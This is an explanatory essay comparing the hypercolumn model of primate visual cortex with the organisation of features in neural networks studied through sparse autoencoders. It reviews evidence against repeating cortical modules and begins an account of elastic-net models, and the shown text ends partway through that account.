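# Do the features of large neural networks form repeating, bounded modules? The hypercolumn model of visual cortex as a guide and a warning

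## What is a hypercolumn, and what would count as one in a neural network?

A hypercolumn is a stretch of the brain's visual cortex whose cells together cover every value of some property, such as the orientation of a line or which eye the image comes from. The neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel introduced the term in 1974. They had moved an electrode across a monkey's cortex and found cells for all the orientations within about a millimetre, and all of them again in the next. Many neuroscientists came to picture the cortex as a tiling of small identical units. Later measurements showed no exact repeat and no visible borders, but the term is still used.

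Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a similar problem. A large language model represents far more properties of text than anyone can inspect one by one. If those properties came in repeating sets with clear boundaries, a researcher could study one set closely and apply the findings to the rest.

### The primary visual cortex

*Brain Mechanisms of Vision* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1979), an account for general readers, describes the cerebral cortex as a folded sheet of nerve cells about two millimetres thick, with roughly 100,000 cells under each square millimetre of surface. The primary visual cortex, or area 17, is the part at the back of the head where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The light-sensitive cells of the retina feed other retinal cells, whose fibres, about a million per eye, make up the optic nerve. Most of these fibres end in the lateral geniculate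 nucleus, a relay deep in the brain whose own fibres run to the cortex.

A physiologist finds out what a single cell responds to by lowering a fine metal electrode beside it and recording its electrical pulses while showing an anaesthetised animal patterns of light. The cell's receptive field is the patch of the scene where light changes its firing. Cells in the relay respond best to a round spot of a particular size. Light in the centre of the field raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it, or the reverse.

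Neighbouring cells in the cortex have neighbouring and mostly overlapping receptive fields, so the cortical surface carries a map of the visual field. The map is heavily distorted. A millimetre of cortex covers about a sixth of a degree at the centre of gaze and about six degrees far out to the side (Hubel's 1981 Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*).

Most cells in the visual cortex respond to a line or edge at one tilt and barely respond to spots. Hubel and Wiesel discovered this by accident in 1958, after hours of showing one cell a black dot on a glass slide and getting no response. The cell fired when they pushed the slide into the ophthalmoscope, the instrument that projected light onto the retina, because the edge of the glass cast a thin straight shadow there. Turning the line by 10 or 20 degrees sharply reduces a cell's response, and a line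 at right angles almost never produces one. The tilt that gives the strongest response is the cell's orientation preference. Its values run from 0 to 180 degrees and then repeat, since a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line.

Cells also differ in ocular dominance, which is how much more they respond to one eye than the other. Every cell in the relay responds to only one eye, but many cells in the cortex respond to both, usually unequally. Hubel and Wiesel found the full range in the cortex, from cells that respond only to the left eye to cells that respond only to the right.

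### From column to hypercolumn

The idea of the cortical column predates the hypercolumn and came from the study of touch. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, at Johns Hopkins, recorded from the part of the cat's cortex that receives signals from the skin and joints. When his electrode went straight down, nearly all the cells along its path responded to the same kind of stimulation, such as pressure on the skin or rotation of a joint, at nearly the same place on the body. When it went in at 45 degrees, the place shifted gradually. He concluded that the cells were arranged in vertical columns at most half a millimetre wide. Haueis (2016), in *The life of the cortical column*, reports that the idea met such disbelief that Mountcastle's co-workers asked to be left off the paper. Mountcastle and the anatomist Tom Powell also could not find any boundaries between columns in the tissue.

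Hubel and Wiesel applied the method to the visual cortex. When an electrode went straight down, the cells along its path all preferred the same orientation. In 1961, using a slanted electrode in a spider monkey, they recorded 53 successive orientations over five hours without one large jump. The preferred angle shifted by about 10 degrees every 0.05 millimetres.

In the later 1970s, they worked with Michael Stryker to find out what shape the regions had when seen from above. They injected a monkey with a radioactive compound that active cells absorb, and moved vertical stripes in front of it for 45 minutes. Slices of the cortex showed bands of active cells about 0.57 millimetres apart, which swirled, branched and rejoined. So an orientation column is more like a curving slab than a pillar, and *Whose cortical column would that be?* (2010), a review by da Costa and Martin, calls the word "column"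 a misnomer. Eye preference had a coarser and simpler layout of alternating left and right stripes, with each pair about 0.8 millimetres across.

The idea of the hypercolumn predates the experiment with Stryker and rests on the electrode recordings. Hubel recalls that it developed gradually, prompted early on by a question at a seminar in Tübingen. Werner Reichardt pointed out that moving across the cortex changes both position in the visual field and preferred orientation, and asked whether a small part of the visual field might therefore get only a few orientations. Hubel answered that it would get all of them, but the question kept bothering him, so he and Wiesel went back to measure how far an electrode must travel before the receptive fields have moved to an entirely new part of the visual field. The distance was about two millimetres everywhere they measured. It stays the same because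 receptive fields are tiny at the centre of gaze and shift little per millimetre of cortex, and both their size and the shift grow in proportion towards the edge of the visual field.

A full cycle of orientations takes up only about 0.5 to 1 millimetre of cortex, and so does a pair of left-eye and right-eye stripes. The cortex serving each part of the visual field therefore has more than enough room for all orientations and both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel called either complete set a hypercolumn, whether it covers 180 degrees of orientation or both eyes.

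Despite the "either" in the definition, many later writers use "hypercolumn" for the whole block of machinery, with both sets in it. Hubel said in his lecture that they could have used the word this way but had not, and that "module" might do for the block. Haueis describes a hypercolumn as a full set of orientations together with a left and a right eye column. In *Analytic Model for Feature Maps in the Primary Visual Cortex*, a mathematical model from 2022, it is an idealised square with one stripe for each eye and all orientations in each stripe. *Spatial frequency representation in V2 and V4 of macaque monkey*, from 2023, extends the word to repeated sets of orientations and colours in areas beyond the primary visual cortex. A counterpart in a network would need each value once if the set covers one property, but every combination of values if it covers two.

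### The ice-cube diagram

Most people know the hypercolumn from a drawing of a rectangular block of cortex, seen from one corner with the brain's surface on top. Vertical cuts in one direction divide the block into broad slabs, marked alternately L and R for the two eyes. Cuts at right angles to these divide it into thin slabs, each marked with a short line tilted a little further than the last, through a total of 180 degrees. Each compartment where a broad slab crosses a thin one corresponds to one eye and one orientation, and the block looks like a tray of ice cubes. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (Schierwagen, 2018) reproduces the drawing to illustrate a cortex made of repeated modules, each with a complete set of feature-processing elements.

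Hubel noted that the heavy lines drawn around each hypercolumn are arbitrary, because the set of orientations can begin at vertical, horizontal or any other angle. The right angles in the drawing were also arbitrary, and he and Wiesel drew the orientation slabs flat for convenience. They compared the cortex to wallpaper or a salt crystal, in which a pattern repeats without a particular starting point. By 1981 Hubel had begun to wonder whether hypercolumns might have real edges, because a new stain had revealed a regular array of dark blobs in monkey cortex.

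Even without edges, a repeating unit was a very appealing idea. Hubel and Wiesel wrote that to know the organisation of one block, a millimetre square and two millimetres deep, is to know it for all of area 17. Hubel added that, for development, the genes would need to specify only one such block and an instruction to make a thousand or so. In 1978 Mountcastle went further and proposed columns as the processing units of the entire cortex. Swindale argues against the idea in *Is the cerebral cortex modular?* (1990), but he begins by granting its appeal, since if the cortex were modular, any finding about one module would hold for all of it.

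This idea rests on an older habit of explanation, which Schierwagen traces to Herbert Simon. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly inside themselves and only weakly with one another. One can study the parts of such a system separately and then combine the results. Schierwagen thinks brains do not meet this condition. But understanding a whole from one unit depends on something like it, and repetition alone is not enough, because a pattern can repeat without being made of separable parts.

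### Units, features and latents

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights. For a given input, the outputs of a layer with *n* units form a list of numbers called the activation vector, which is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Current language models are transformers, which split text into short pieces called tokens and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it.

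Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out how a neural network produces its outputs. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares it to working out what a computer program does from its compiled binary code, where the network's weights correspond to the code. The usual starting point is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. In the easiest case, one unit represents one feature, such as a unit that responds to pictures of clowns. More often, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a feature is represented by a pattern across many units.

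In the linear picture, a feature is a direction in activation space, and the further the activation vector extends along it, the more strongly the feature is present. In a well-known example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles that relies heavily on this picture, has since revised its wording to allow for features with more than one dimension. Another essay in the series, which is openly speculative, treats features as the "microscopic" scale of the subject and expresses the hope that there is larger structure above them.

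The web essay *feature manifolds* points out that if we rotated the residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. The choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary, and coordinate 12 is not next to coordinate 13 in the way that one cell in the cortex is next to another.

A further complication is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, but a third cannot be perpendicular to both. If the directions for different features don't have to be exactly perpendicular, a network can fit in many more features than it has dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, because activating one also activates others to a lesser extent.

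Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to pull the features apart again. An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, an encoder turns the activations into a long list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds them from that list:

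$$z_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot a + b_i), \qquad \hat{a} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i.$$

Here *a* is the original vector of *n* numbers. The first equation gives the list, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>m</sub>, with *m* much larger than *n*. Each *z*<sub>i</sub> is a weighted sum of the entries of *a* (the weights are *e*<sub>i</sub>) plus a constant *b*<sub>i</sub>, passed through σ, a function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The second equation approximates *a* by adding up the dictionary entries *d*<sub>i</sub>, which are directions in activation space, each multiplied by its *z*<sub>i</sub>, and a constant vector *c*. Training penalises both errors in the copy and the use of many entries at once, so most of the *m* numbers are zero for any one input.

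Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. A latent may match a feature that the network uses, or it may be a by-product of the method, in which the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty. The method is older than language models. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) describes early sparse autoencoders that were trained directly on images and whose latents included edges.

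### Four tests

A group of features would resemble the unit in the ice-cube drawing if it were complete, repeated, and bounded, and if different methods agreed on it.

Completeness means that every value of the property is present. A patch of cortex with cells for all orientations except those near vertical would not contain a hypercolumn. Similarly, a group of latents in a language model for Monday to Saturday, but not Sunday, would be incomplete. However, a missing latent does not prove that the network lacks the feature, since the SAE may have missed it.

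Repetition means that the same set recurs with something else changed. In the monkey, the cycle of orientations repeats about every 0.57 millimetres, each time for a slightly different part of the visual field. A language model would have something comparable if it had one set of features for tense and number in English and a second set, with the same internal arrangement, for French. A single set of features that differ only in the value of some variable is a feature family, which is not a repeating unit even if it is complete.

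A module is a group with a boundary, meaning that similarity or connection drops at the group's edge. The whisker area of a rodent's cortex has such boundaries, because each whisker has its own separate patch of cells. *Whose cortical column would that be?* notes that these patches would qualify as columns even under a strict definition that requires walls between neighbours. In a network, a researcher could measure how often latents are active together, or how strongly weights connect them, and check whether the figure is much lower between members and non-members than among members. Running a clustering program is not enough to show a boundary, because many such programs will divide any set of points into as many clusters as the user requests.

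The criterion of agreement comes from Swindale, who argued that if modules are to simplify the description of the cortex, different ways of revealing them should give similar estimates of their size and shape. The stripes for the two eyes meet this criterion well. Electrodes showed a switch of eye about every half millimetre, and four anatomical methods then showed the same stripes in the tissue. Estimates for the proposed general-purpose module disagreed from the start. János Szentágothai and John Eccles put its width at 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres and Mountcastle at 0.5 to 1, which makes Mountcastle's module 3 to 25 times larger in area. In a network, the same groups should appear whether one sorts latents by direction, by joint activity or by the effect of switching them off, and they should still appear when the size of the SAE's dictionary changes.

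By these standards, the hypercolumn of 1974 was complete by definition, and Hubel and Wiesel believed that it repeated, but they said explicitly that it had no fixed edges. A network could therefore match their idea closely and still have no modules. A boundary is still worth requiring, because a researcher who wants to divide a network into parts and study them one at a time needs to know where each part ends.

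### Has anyone looked for hypercolumns in trained networks?

A short search of the literature found no study that tests trained networks for hypercolumns by name, but it did find networks designed with hypercolumns from the start. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) groups units called minicolumns into hypercolumns and trains the network on small images of handwritten digits and clothing. Each hypercolumn comes to cover one region of the image, and its minicolumns respond to different patterns within that region. *Spiking representation learning for associative memories* (2024) uses several identical hypercolumns and defines each one as the reach of local inhibition, so that the units inside it compete with one another. Such networks learn the patterns their units respond to, but their designers chose the repetition and the boundaries,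 which are therefore not evidence of what ordinary training produces.

Two other papers are related to this question. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) discusses repeated modules in neural networks in light of the minicolumn hypothesis, which concerns a much smaller unit than the hypercolumn. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) examines how SAE features are arranged in activation space at three scales, which it calls "atom", "brain" and "galaxy". It describes these names as playful analogies that are not meant to be precise.

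The comparison between cortex and networks has to draw on separate studies. Neuroscientists measured maps in animals, and interpretability researchers measured features in language and image models, mostly without considering the other group's question. A likeness between the two is therefore an inference, except where researchers made the connection themselves.

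## Why did researchers stop treating the hypercolumn as a repeating unit?

A repeating unit needs a single size, and everything that varies across the cortex has to fit into it. In the 1970s the monkey's visual cortex seemed to fit this description, because a full cycle of orientations and a pair of eye stripes each took up between 0.5 and 1 millimetre. Better measurements then showed that the two lengths differed. From 1986 neuroscientists could film the activity of many square millimetres of cortex at once, and the layout they saw was much less regular than the ice-cube drawing. In 1990 Swindale argued that even the primary visual cortex of primates did not consist of modules.

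### Patterns with different periods

Swindale reasoned that if one kind of module produced all the patterns in the cortex, their periods should be equal, or at least small whole multiples of one another, and the patterns should stay in the same alignment everywhere. In the published figures he gathered for the monkey, eye preference repeats about every 800 micrometres (0.8 millimetres) and preferred orientation about every 570. The dark blobs that had made Hubel wonder whether modules have real edges are patches rich in the enzyme cytochrome oxidase, and they repeat every 250 to 350 micrometres.

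A fourth figure comes from receptive-field scatter. The receptive fields of neighbouring cells are scattered around the positions expected from a smooth map of the visual field. Hubel and Wiesel used the amount of scatter to estimate that a processing unit is 1 to 2 millimetres across. A unit of that size would hold between 8 and 64 of the modules that the cytochrome oxidase patches suggest.

The first two periods fit together badly. Suppose both patterns run along the same line and start at the same point. After one eye cycle of 800 micrometres, the orientation pattern is 230 micrometres into its second cycle, so the next left-eye stripe starts at an orientation about 73 degrees from that of the first. The two patterns nearly realign only after 4 millimetres, because five eye cycles measure 4,000 micrometres and seven orientation cycles measure 3,990. A block that repeated both patterns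 would have to be 4 millimetres long and would contain every orientation seven times.

The distance after which the two patterns are back in step depends heavily on the periods used. Swindale (1992), in *A model for the coordinated development of columnar systems*, measured both periods on one published map and found that the orientation period was 0.76 of the eye period, compared with 0.71 for periods of 570 and 800 micrometres. At a ratio of three to four, the patterns would be back in step after about 2.4 millimetres, which is still three times the width of a pair of eye stripes.

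As Swindale acknowledged, patterns with different periods can still share a repeating unit. If the orientation bands cross the eye stripes at right angles, as in the ice-cube arrangement that Hubel and Wiesel proposed, each pattern repeats in its own direction and the periods don't have to match. A rectangle of 800 by 570 micrometres then contains both eyes and all orientations for each, and copies of it cover the surface. Another constant angle would also work, with a slanted tile. But Swindale objected that monkeys lack the long, parallel orientation bands needed to keep the angle constant. Their eye stripes are mostly parallel, but the regions that share an orientation are short, elongated blobs that cross the stripes at various angles.

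Even patterns of about the same size did not line up. A stain for another enzyme, butyrylcholinesterase, produces patches similar to the cytochrome oxidase ones, but the two sets are structurally unrelated. Two researchers who used different stains to find the modules would therefore draw different modules, and Swindale thought this kind of disagreement was fatal to the idea.

Measurements in the cat gave further evidence against a repeating unit. In area 17 of the cat, orientation repeats about every 1,100 micrometres and eye preference about every 850. In the neighbouring area 18, eye preference has the longer cycle, at about 1,800 micrometres compared with 1,300 for orientation. Comparisons of the two layouts in these areas revealed no common subunit. When Swindale wrote, researchers had also found no cytochrome oxidase patches in any of the non-primate species they had examined. In Old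 World monkeys, area 18 has a different kind of patch, alternating thick and thin stripes that repeat about every 2.2 millimetres. Beyond area 18, the staining varies irregularly. Hubel and Wiesel had hoped that knowing one block would mean knowing all of area 17, and Mountcastle had hoped the same for the entire cortex. Swindale's figures are strong evidence against Mountcastle's hope but weaker evidence against Hubel and Wiesel's, because different parts of area 17 do resemble each other closely.

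Swindale offered an explanation for both facts. The cortex stores information about the world as well as processing it, and stored information is rarely regular. A computer's memory board, for example, has identical chips that hold irregular patterns of bits. He suspected that in the cortex the storage and its contents are the same structure, so an area's layout reflects what it has to represent. Area 17 would then look nearly uniform because the same edges appear in every part of the visual field, especially in animals that constantly move their eyes. This explanation is a conjecture, but the mismatch of periods does not depend on it.

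### What the cameras showed

An electrode samples the cortex along only one line, so researchers had to guess the layout on either side. In 1986 Gary Blasdel and Guy Salama treated a macaque's cortex with a dye whose optical properties change with the cells' voltage, and recorded activity across an area of about 5 by 8 millimetres while they showed the animal different stimuli. Other groups later recorded activity without a dye by measuring slight changes in the light that active cortex reflects.

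To make an orientation map from such images, researchers combine each point's responses to gratings at several angles. Each response counts as an arrow whose length is the strength of the response, *r*<sub>k</sub>, and whose direction is twice the angle of the grating, θ<sub>k</sub>:

$$z = \sum_k r_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}, \qquad \theta_{\text{preferred}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\arg z.$$

Doubling the angle makes lines at 0 and 180 degrees count as the same line. The preferred orientation is half the angle of the summed arrow *z*, and the length of *z* indicates how selective the point is.

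In some places the maps do look like the ice-cube drawing. In these places, called linear zones, the preferred orientation changes steadily, and points that share an orientation form parallel bands. Elsewhere, bands for all orientations converge on a single point, like the spokes of a wheel. Researchers call this arrangement a pinwheel, a name that became common after Tobias Bonhoeffer and Amiram Grinvald described pinwheels in the cat in 1991. The arrows cancel at the centre of a pinwheel, so *z* is zero there and the map gives no preferred orientation. The maps also contain fractures, short strips where the preferred orientation changes very fast.

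Swindale reported that the parallel bands in Blasdel and Salama's map rarely extended more than a millimetre and that their direction varied from region to region. The pinwheels were irregularly placed, with none in some large areas and pairs close together elsewhere. If the map were made of identical tiles, the pinwheels would be at the same positions in every tile.

In *A comparison between a neural network model*, Obermayer, Schulten and Blasdel found a similar pattern in four macaques, which they described as "local correlation and global disorder". Orientations repeated on average every 710 ± 50 micrometres, and they estimated that the orderly change of orientation broke down after 820 ± 130 micrometres. Orientation therefore changes steadily for little more than one cycle before the bands turn or run into a pinwheel.

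Several findings show that the orientation map is nevertheless related to the eye stripes. To test whether pinwheels are concentrated in the middle of the stripes, Swindale divided the 1986 map into two nearly equal parts, one within about 100 micrometres of a stripe border and the other covering the stripe centres. The centres took up 52 per cent of the area and contained 69 pinwheels, against 42 near the borders. If the pinwheels' positions were unrelated to the stripes, about 58 of the 111 would have been in the centres. The difference was statistically significant, but more than a third of the pinwheels were still near the borders.

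Obermayer and Blasdel published a fuller analysis of adult macaques in 1993. *Development of Orientation and Ocular Dominance Columns in Infant Macaques*, by Obermayer, Kiorpes and Blasdel, gives adult figures alongside those for infants. Linear zones covered 43 per cent of the measured adult cortex. The orientation bands crossed the eye stripes within 18 degrees of a right angle in 18.0 per cent of the total area, and ran within 18 degrees of parallel in 2.7 per cent. If the directions of the bands and stripes were unrelated, each of these ranges would hold a fifth of the linear zones, or about 8.6 per cent of the total area. The bands therefore tended strongly to cross the stripes at right angles, with about twice the expected area near perpendicular and less than a third of it near parallel.

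In the same data, only 18 per cent of the cortical area matched the drawing, with parallel bands that crossed the eye stripes at close to a right angle. Hubel and Wiesel had identified a real tendency, but the drawing shows it as if it held everywhere.

The eye stripes also affect the spacing of the orientation map. In the four macaques, orientations repeated every 660 micrometres along the stripes but every 840 across them. Obermayer and colleagues suggest that the map stretches to fit the wider spacing of the stripes. This makes the calculation with 570 and 800 less conclusive, because across the stripes the two spacings are closer than the overall average suggests, though still not equal.

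Measurements from infants also count against a fixed unit. At 3.5 weeks, eye preference repeated every 686 micrometres and orientation every 660, a ratio of nearly one to one. In the adult, the figures were 950 and 768. The eye stripes seem to spread apart as the cortex grows, while the orientation pattern keeps roughly the same spacing. A unit containing one cycle of each could not keep its proportions through such growth. The figures for different ages come from different animals, though, and the researchers say that confirming the change would require following the same animal over time.

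### Pinwheels and patches

One proposal could have saved a version of the unit by pairing cytochrome oxidase patches with pinwheel centres. Cells in the patches have little or no orientation preference, and pinwheel centres also seem weakly tuned to orientation in optical images. Both tend to lie along the middle of the eye stripes. If each patch contained exactly one pinwheel centre, the pair would mark the centre of a natural unit, even if the distance between units varied.

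Eyal Bartfeld and Grinvald tested this in 1992 by imaging macaque cortex and then staining the same tissue. They reported that pinwheels and patches did not coincide, and that cells near the pinwheel centres were as well tuned as cells elsewhere. In a later experiment on owl monkeys, researchers estimated that there were about twice as many pinwheels as patches, which would make a one-to-one match impossible. Grinvald's group kept the hypercolumn but proposed a new version in which pinwheels and patches were staggered, and this version entered the textbooks.

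Optical recordings may not be sharp enough to locate or count pinwheels reliably. *Physical limits to spatial resolution of optical recording* (Polimeni, Granquist-Fraser and colleagues, 2005) simulated the paths of light through cortical tissue and combined the result with a model of the camera's lenses. A single point of activity appeared as a blur about 240 micrometres wide, several times the 50 micrometres claimed in some reviews. In an ordinary photograph, blur widens a bright spot but leaves its centre in the right place on average. In an orientation map, blur adds together the arrows that represent the preferred orientations of neighbouring points, which moves the pinwheel centres, where the arrows cancel. In the simulations, pinwheels moved by an average of 116 micrometres. Neighbouring pinwheels that turned in opposite directions sometimes merged and vanished, and the filters researchers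 use to clean up their images could create false ones, in some cases doubling the number.

A patch measures only about 150 by 250 micrometres, so a shift of 116 micrometres could make aligned pinwheels and patches look misaligned. Polimeni and colleagues concluded that the older view, in which pinwheels and patches coincide, was the only one with reliable support. Their simulation does not establish this, because they gave the artificial map the same spacing as the patches, as the older view predicts, and blur harms a fine pattern more than a coarse one. They do show that cameras of that kind could not settle the question. Even if pinwheels and patches matched perfectly, the units would not have a standard size, because the number of patches per square millimetre varies by a factor of two between individual macaques.

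### The missing borders

The evidence so far concerns what cells respond to. A unit might still have borders in its wiring, if its cells connected mainly to one another. But Hubel and Wiesel noted in 1974 that an orientation column was at most about 30 micrometres thick, whereas the branches of most cells spread in all directions, in some cases for millimetres.

*Whose cortical column would that be?* examines this problem with reconstructions of single cells from area 17 of the cat. Researchers had filled the cells with a tracer and mapped their boutons, the small swellings on a nerve fibre where it makes contact with other cells. The boutons form clusters, and the largest usually surrounds the cell itself. Da Costa and Martin laid these local clusters over orientation maps from separate experiments. In layer 4, where most signals from the relay arrive, a cluster was about as wide as a patch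 of cortex that responds to one orientation. In layers 2 and 3, nearer the surface, clusters were about 600 micrometres wide, and many reached cells that respond best to an orientation at right angles to the source cell's.

According to the review, a cluster 600 micrometres wide is enough to cover a complete hypercolumn. That is true for the shortest orientation cycles, which are about 500 micrometres long. But Swindale's figure for area 17 of the cat is about 1,100 micrometres per cycle, so the cluster would cover a little over half a cycle in a linear zone and more near a pinwheel. On either figure, the connections spread far beyond one orientation column, and the reconstructions show no sign of a boundary where they stop. Cluster size also varies greatly from cell to cell, whereas a standard module should produce clusters of a standard size.

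The evidence for borders is no better at a smaller scale. The upward-reaching branches of cortical cells form vertical bundles, 30 to 50 micrometres apart, which Mountcastle took to be the basis of his columns. In slices from the touch area of the mouse, two cells in the same bundle were no more likely to connect than two cells in adjacent bundles, so the bundles fail the boundary test for a module. Another analysis estimated that 92 per cent of the boutons inside such a narrow column belong to cells more than 100 micrometres away.

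Hubel and Wiesel had also looked for borders in the responses. They thought that preferred orientation sometimes jumped by about 10 degrees between columns 25 to 50 micrometres wide, but they could not rule out a continuous change. Other researchers found that in the cat, the preferences of cells along a single vertical path scatter by 8 to 23 degrees, which would hide steps of that size.

Da Costa and Martin propose that a wiring pattern, rather than a block of cells, repeats across the cortex. Their "canonical circuit" describes which types of cell in which layers excite or inhibit which others, and they think all areas of the cortex share it. They say it is not a module, and it has no particular width or number of cells. If they are right, researchers could study the circuit in one place and expect to find it elsewhere, as they once hoped to do with the hypercolumn, but they could not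 use it to decide where to divide the cortex.

### Animals without columns

The stripes for the two eyes are the most clearly defined part of the system, yet their width varies by a factor of two within one hemisphere of a rhesus monkey, although the density of cells appears uniform. Some monkeys lack the stripes altogether.

Some squirrel monkeys have eye columns and others do not. Adams and Horton (2006), in *Monocular Cells Without Ocular Dominance Columns*, treated this as a natural experiment, since any difference between the two groups might reveal what the columns are for. They recorded from nine monkeys and then labelled the columns in the tissue. They found that cortex without eye columns can still have cells that respond to only one eye.

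The stains used to look for columns could have missed faint ones. In *The Expression Patterns of Cytochrome Oxidase and Immediate-Early Genes*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2021) silenced one eye in squirrel monkeys and looked instead for the products of two genes that nerve cells switch on when they are active. Eye columns should have appeared as alternating active and inactive stripes, but the researchers found none in these monkeys either.

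The marmoset, another South American monkey, seems to have one half of Hubel and Wiesel's scheme without the other. According to the review *A simpler primate brain*, marmosets have an orientation map with pinwheels, much like cats and macaques, but no one has reported strong evidence of working eye columns in any individual. Eye columns probably form during development and then disappear, though they can last into adulthood if researchers close one of a young marmoset's eyes. The review suggests that the columns seen in other adult primates may be leftovers of development.

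Rodents lack the other half of the scheme, the orderly orientation columns. Rats and mice have many cells with clear orientation preferences, but cells with different preferences are mixed together without apparent order. Da Costa and Martin compare this arrangement to a spilled box of coloured sweets. Rodents do seem to have eye columns, although neuroscientists long believed otherwise, as the review *Development of ocular dominance columns across rodents and other species* describes. *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, from 2025, reports clusters of cells that favour the same eye, and earlier work had found such clusters in rats. Lists of which species have columns may therefore be incomplete, because less sensitive methods can miss them.

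Eye columns were originally thought to serve depth vision, but the squirrel monkeys made that hard to maintain. In 2005 Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams concluded from such variation that the column was a structure without a function. Their conclusion is stronger than the evidence requires. Some animals see without columns, so columns aren't necessary for sight, but they could still help the animals that have them, for instance by shortening the connections between cells that work together. An editorial on *Cortical Maps* (2022) still lists whether maps have any real function as an open question. The variation is more damaging to the idea of a universal building block. Of the block that Hubel and Wiesel described, a marmoset has only the orientation columns, and a mouse has at most an orderly layout of eye preference.

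### What remains of the hypercolumn

None of this contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel inferred from their measurements. Haueis quotes their conclusion that 2 to 3 millimetres of cortex contains "by a comfortable margin" the machinery for its part of the visual field. That claim doesn't require identical tiles, only a region wide enough to include all the orientations and, in animals with eye stripes, both eyes. The hypercolumn is still a measure of the typical distance or area that contains a complete set of values, just as waves on a lake have a typical length even though no two are identical and none is walled off.

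Many neuroscientists now use the word in this way. *Spatial frequency representation in V2 and V4 of macaque monkey* treats a hypercolumn as a local region with a full range of preferred spatial frequencies, from coarse stripes to fine ones. The researchers imaged the cortex of three macaques and compared the maps of spatial frequency and orientation. Where cells were strongly tuned to orientation, lines of equal orientation most often crossed lines of equal spatial frequency at angles between 60 and 90 degrees. Such crossings fit many combinations of the two properties into a small space and don't require straight bands or borders. For V2, also called area 18, the study describes the traditional hypercolumn as one cycle of the alternating stripes.

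These hypercolumns differ from one another. Those near the centre of gaze cover finer stripes, and the whole range shifts towards coarser ones further out. The study also notes that orientation and colour regions in V2 and V4 do not simply repeat those of the primary visual cortex, although they share the same names. It offers, as a suggestion, a general plan for hypercolumns across these areas, in which two main properties vary at right angles and others are added. This is a much looser kind of repetition than exact copies of a single unit.

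Researchers now use the regular tile mainly in theory, because it makes the mathematics manageable. Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten, in a comparison of models with data, listed the ice-cube drawing among "pattern models", which are meant to describe the observed layout concisely. *Analytic Model for Feature Maps in the Primary Visual Cortex* replaces the drawing's straight orientation bands with pinwheels. In each square tile, each eye's stripe contains two pinwheels that turn in opposite directions, with their centres exactly in the middle of the stripe. Real pinwheel centres only tend to lie near the middle, but the regular square makes it possible to describe the map with a few waves and calculate activity across many hypercolumns.

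Some theorists keep more of the original hypercolumn model. *A Riemannian Geometry Theory of Three-Dimensional Binocular Visual Perception* (2018) treats each hypercolumn, together with the parts of the two retinas connected to it, as a "functional visual processing module".

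## How can a map be orderly without a repeating unit?

The maps that neuroscientists measured are irregular but far from random. Any visual cortex has to fit several properties of a scene onto one sheet of cells, and theorists have tried to derive the maps' mixture of order and disorder from this problem.

### Too many properties for one sheet

Two numbers specify a point on the cortical surface. Describing a short line shown to one eye takes at least four: two for its position in the visual field, one for its orientation and one for the eye. If position were the only property, a smooth map could give every place in the visual field its own patch of cortex and keep neighbouring places together. With four numbers to represent, no map can give every combination its own patch and also keep all similar combinations together.

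Theorists picture the cortex as a sheet that folds and twists through a space of possible stimuli. More folding improves its coverage of that space but makes the map less continuous. Similarly, a thread that passes close to every point in a square box has to fold back and forth many times, so two points that almost touch in the box can be far apart along the thread. *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture* (Keil and Wolf, 2011) explains that poor coverage would leave an animal blind to some combinations of position and orientation. Poor continuity would require more wiring, because cells with similar preferences would no longer be neighbours.

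Orientation is also continuous, so a separate slab for every angle would require infinitely many slabs. Yamagishi, in *Spontaneous symmetry breaking and the formation of columnar structures*, points out that the cortex doesn't need them. A detector that measures a line's orientation very precisely must be less precise about the line's position along its own length. The useful group of cells may be a narrow band of orientations or a broad one, depending on which kind of precision a task requires. Yamagishi concludes that an orientation module has no definite boundary and that its size is only statistical.

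### The elastic net

In 1990, Durbin and Mitchison turned the compromise between coverage and continuity into a mathematical model of the cortex, the elastic net. Their version includes position and orientation but not eye preference. Two functions describe the state of the model cortex. The function *p*(*x*) gives the place in the visual field that cells at the cortical point *x* respond to. The function *z*(*x*) gives the same kind of arrow as in the maps from optical images, and half the arrow's phase, or angle, is the preferred orientation.

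Each possible map has a cost, and the best map is the one with the lowest:

$$F = \sigma^2 C + R.$$

*C* is the coverage term. For stimuli with position *s*<sub>r</sub> and an orientation arrow *s*<sub>z</sub>, it is

$$C = -\left\langle \ln \int \exp\!\left(-\frac{|s_z - z(y)|^2 + |s_r - p(y)|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) d^2y \right\rangle.$$

The exponential is close to 1 at cortical points *y* whose preferences match the stimulus and close to 0 where they match badly. The number σ sets how close the match has to be. The integral adds up the matches over the whole sheet, and the minus sign means that a larger total lowers *C*. The angle brackets stand for an average over all stimuli, so *C* is high if many stimuli match no part of the cortex.

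*R* is the continuity term. Its part for orientation is

$$R_z = \frac{\eta}{2}\int |\nabla z(y)|^2\, d^2y.$$

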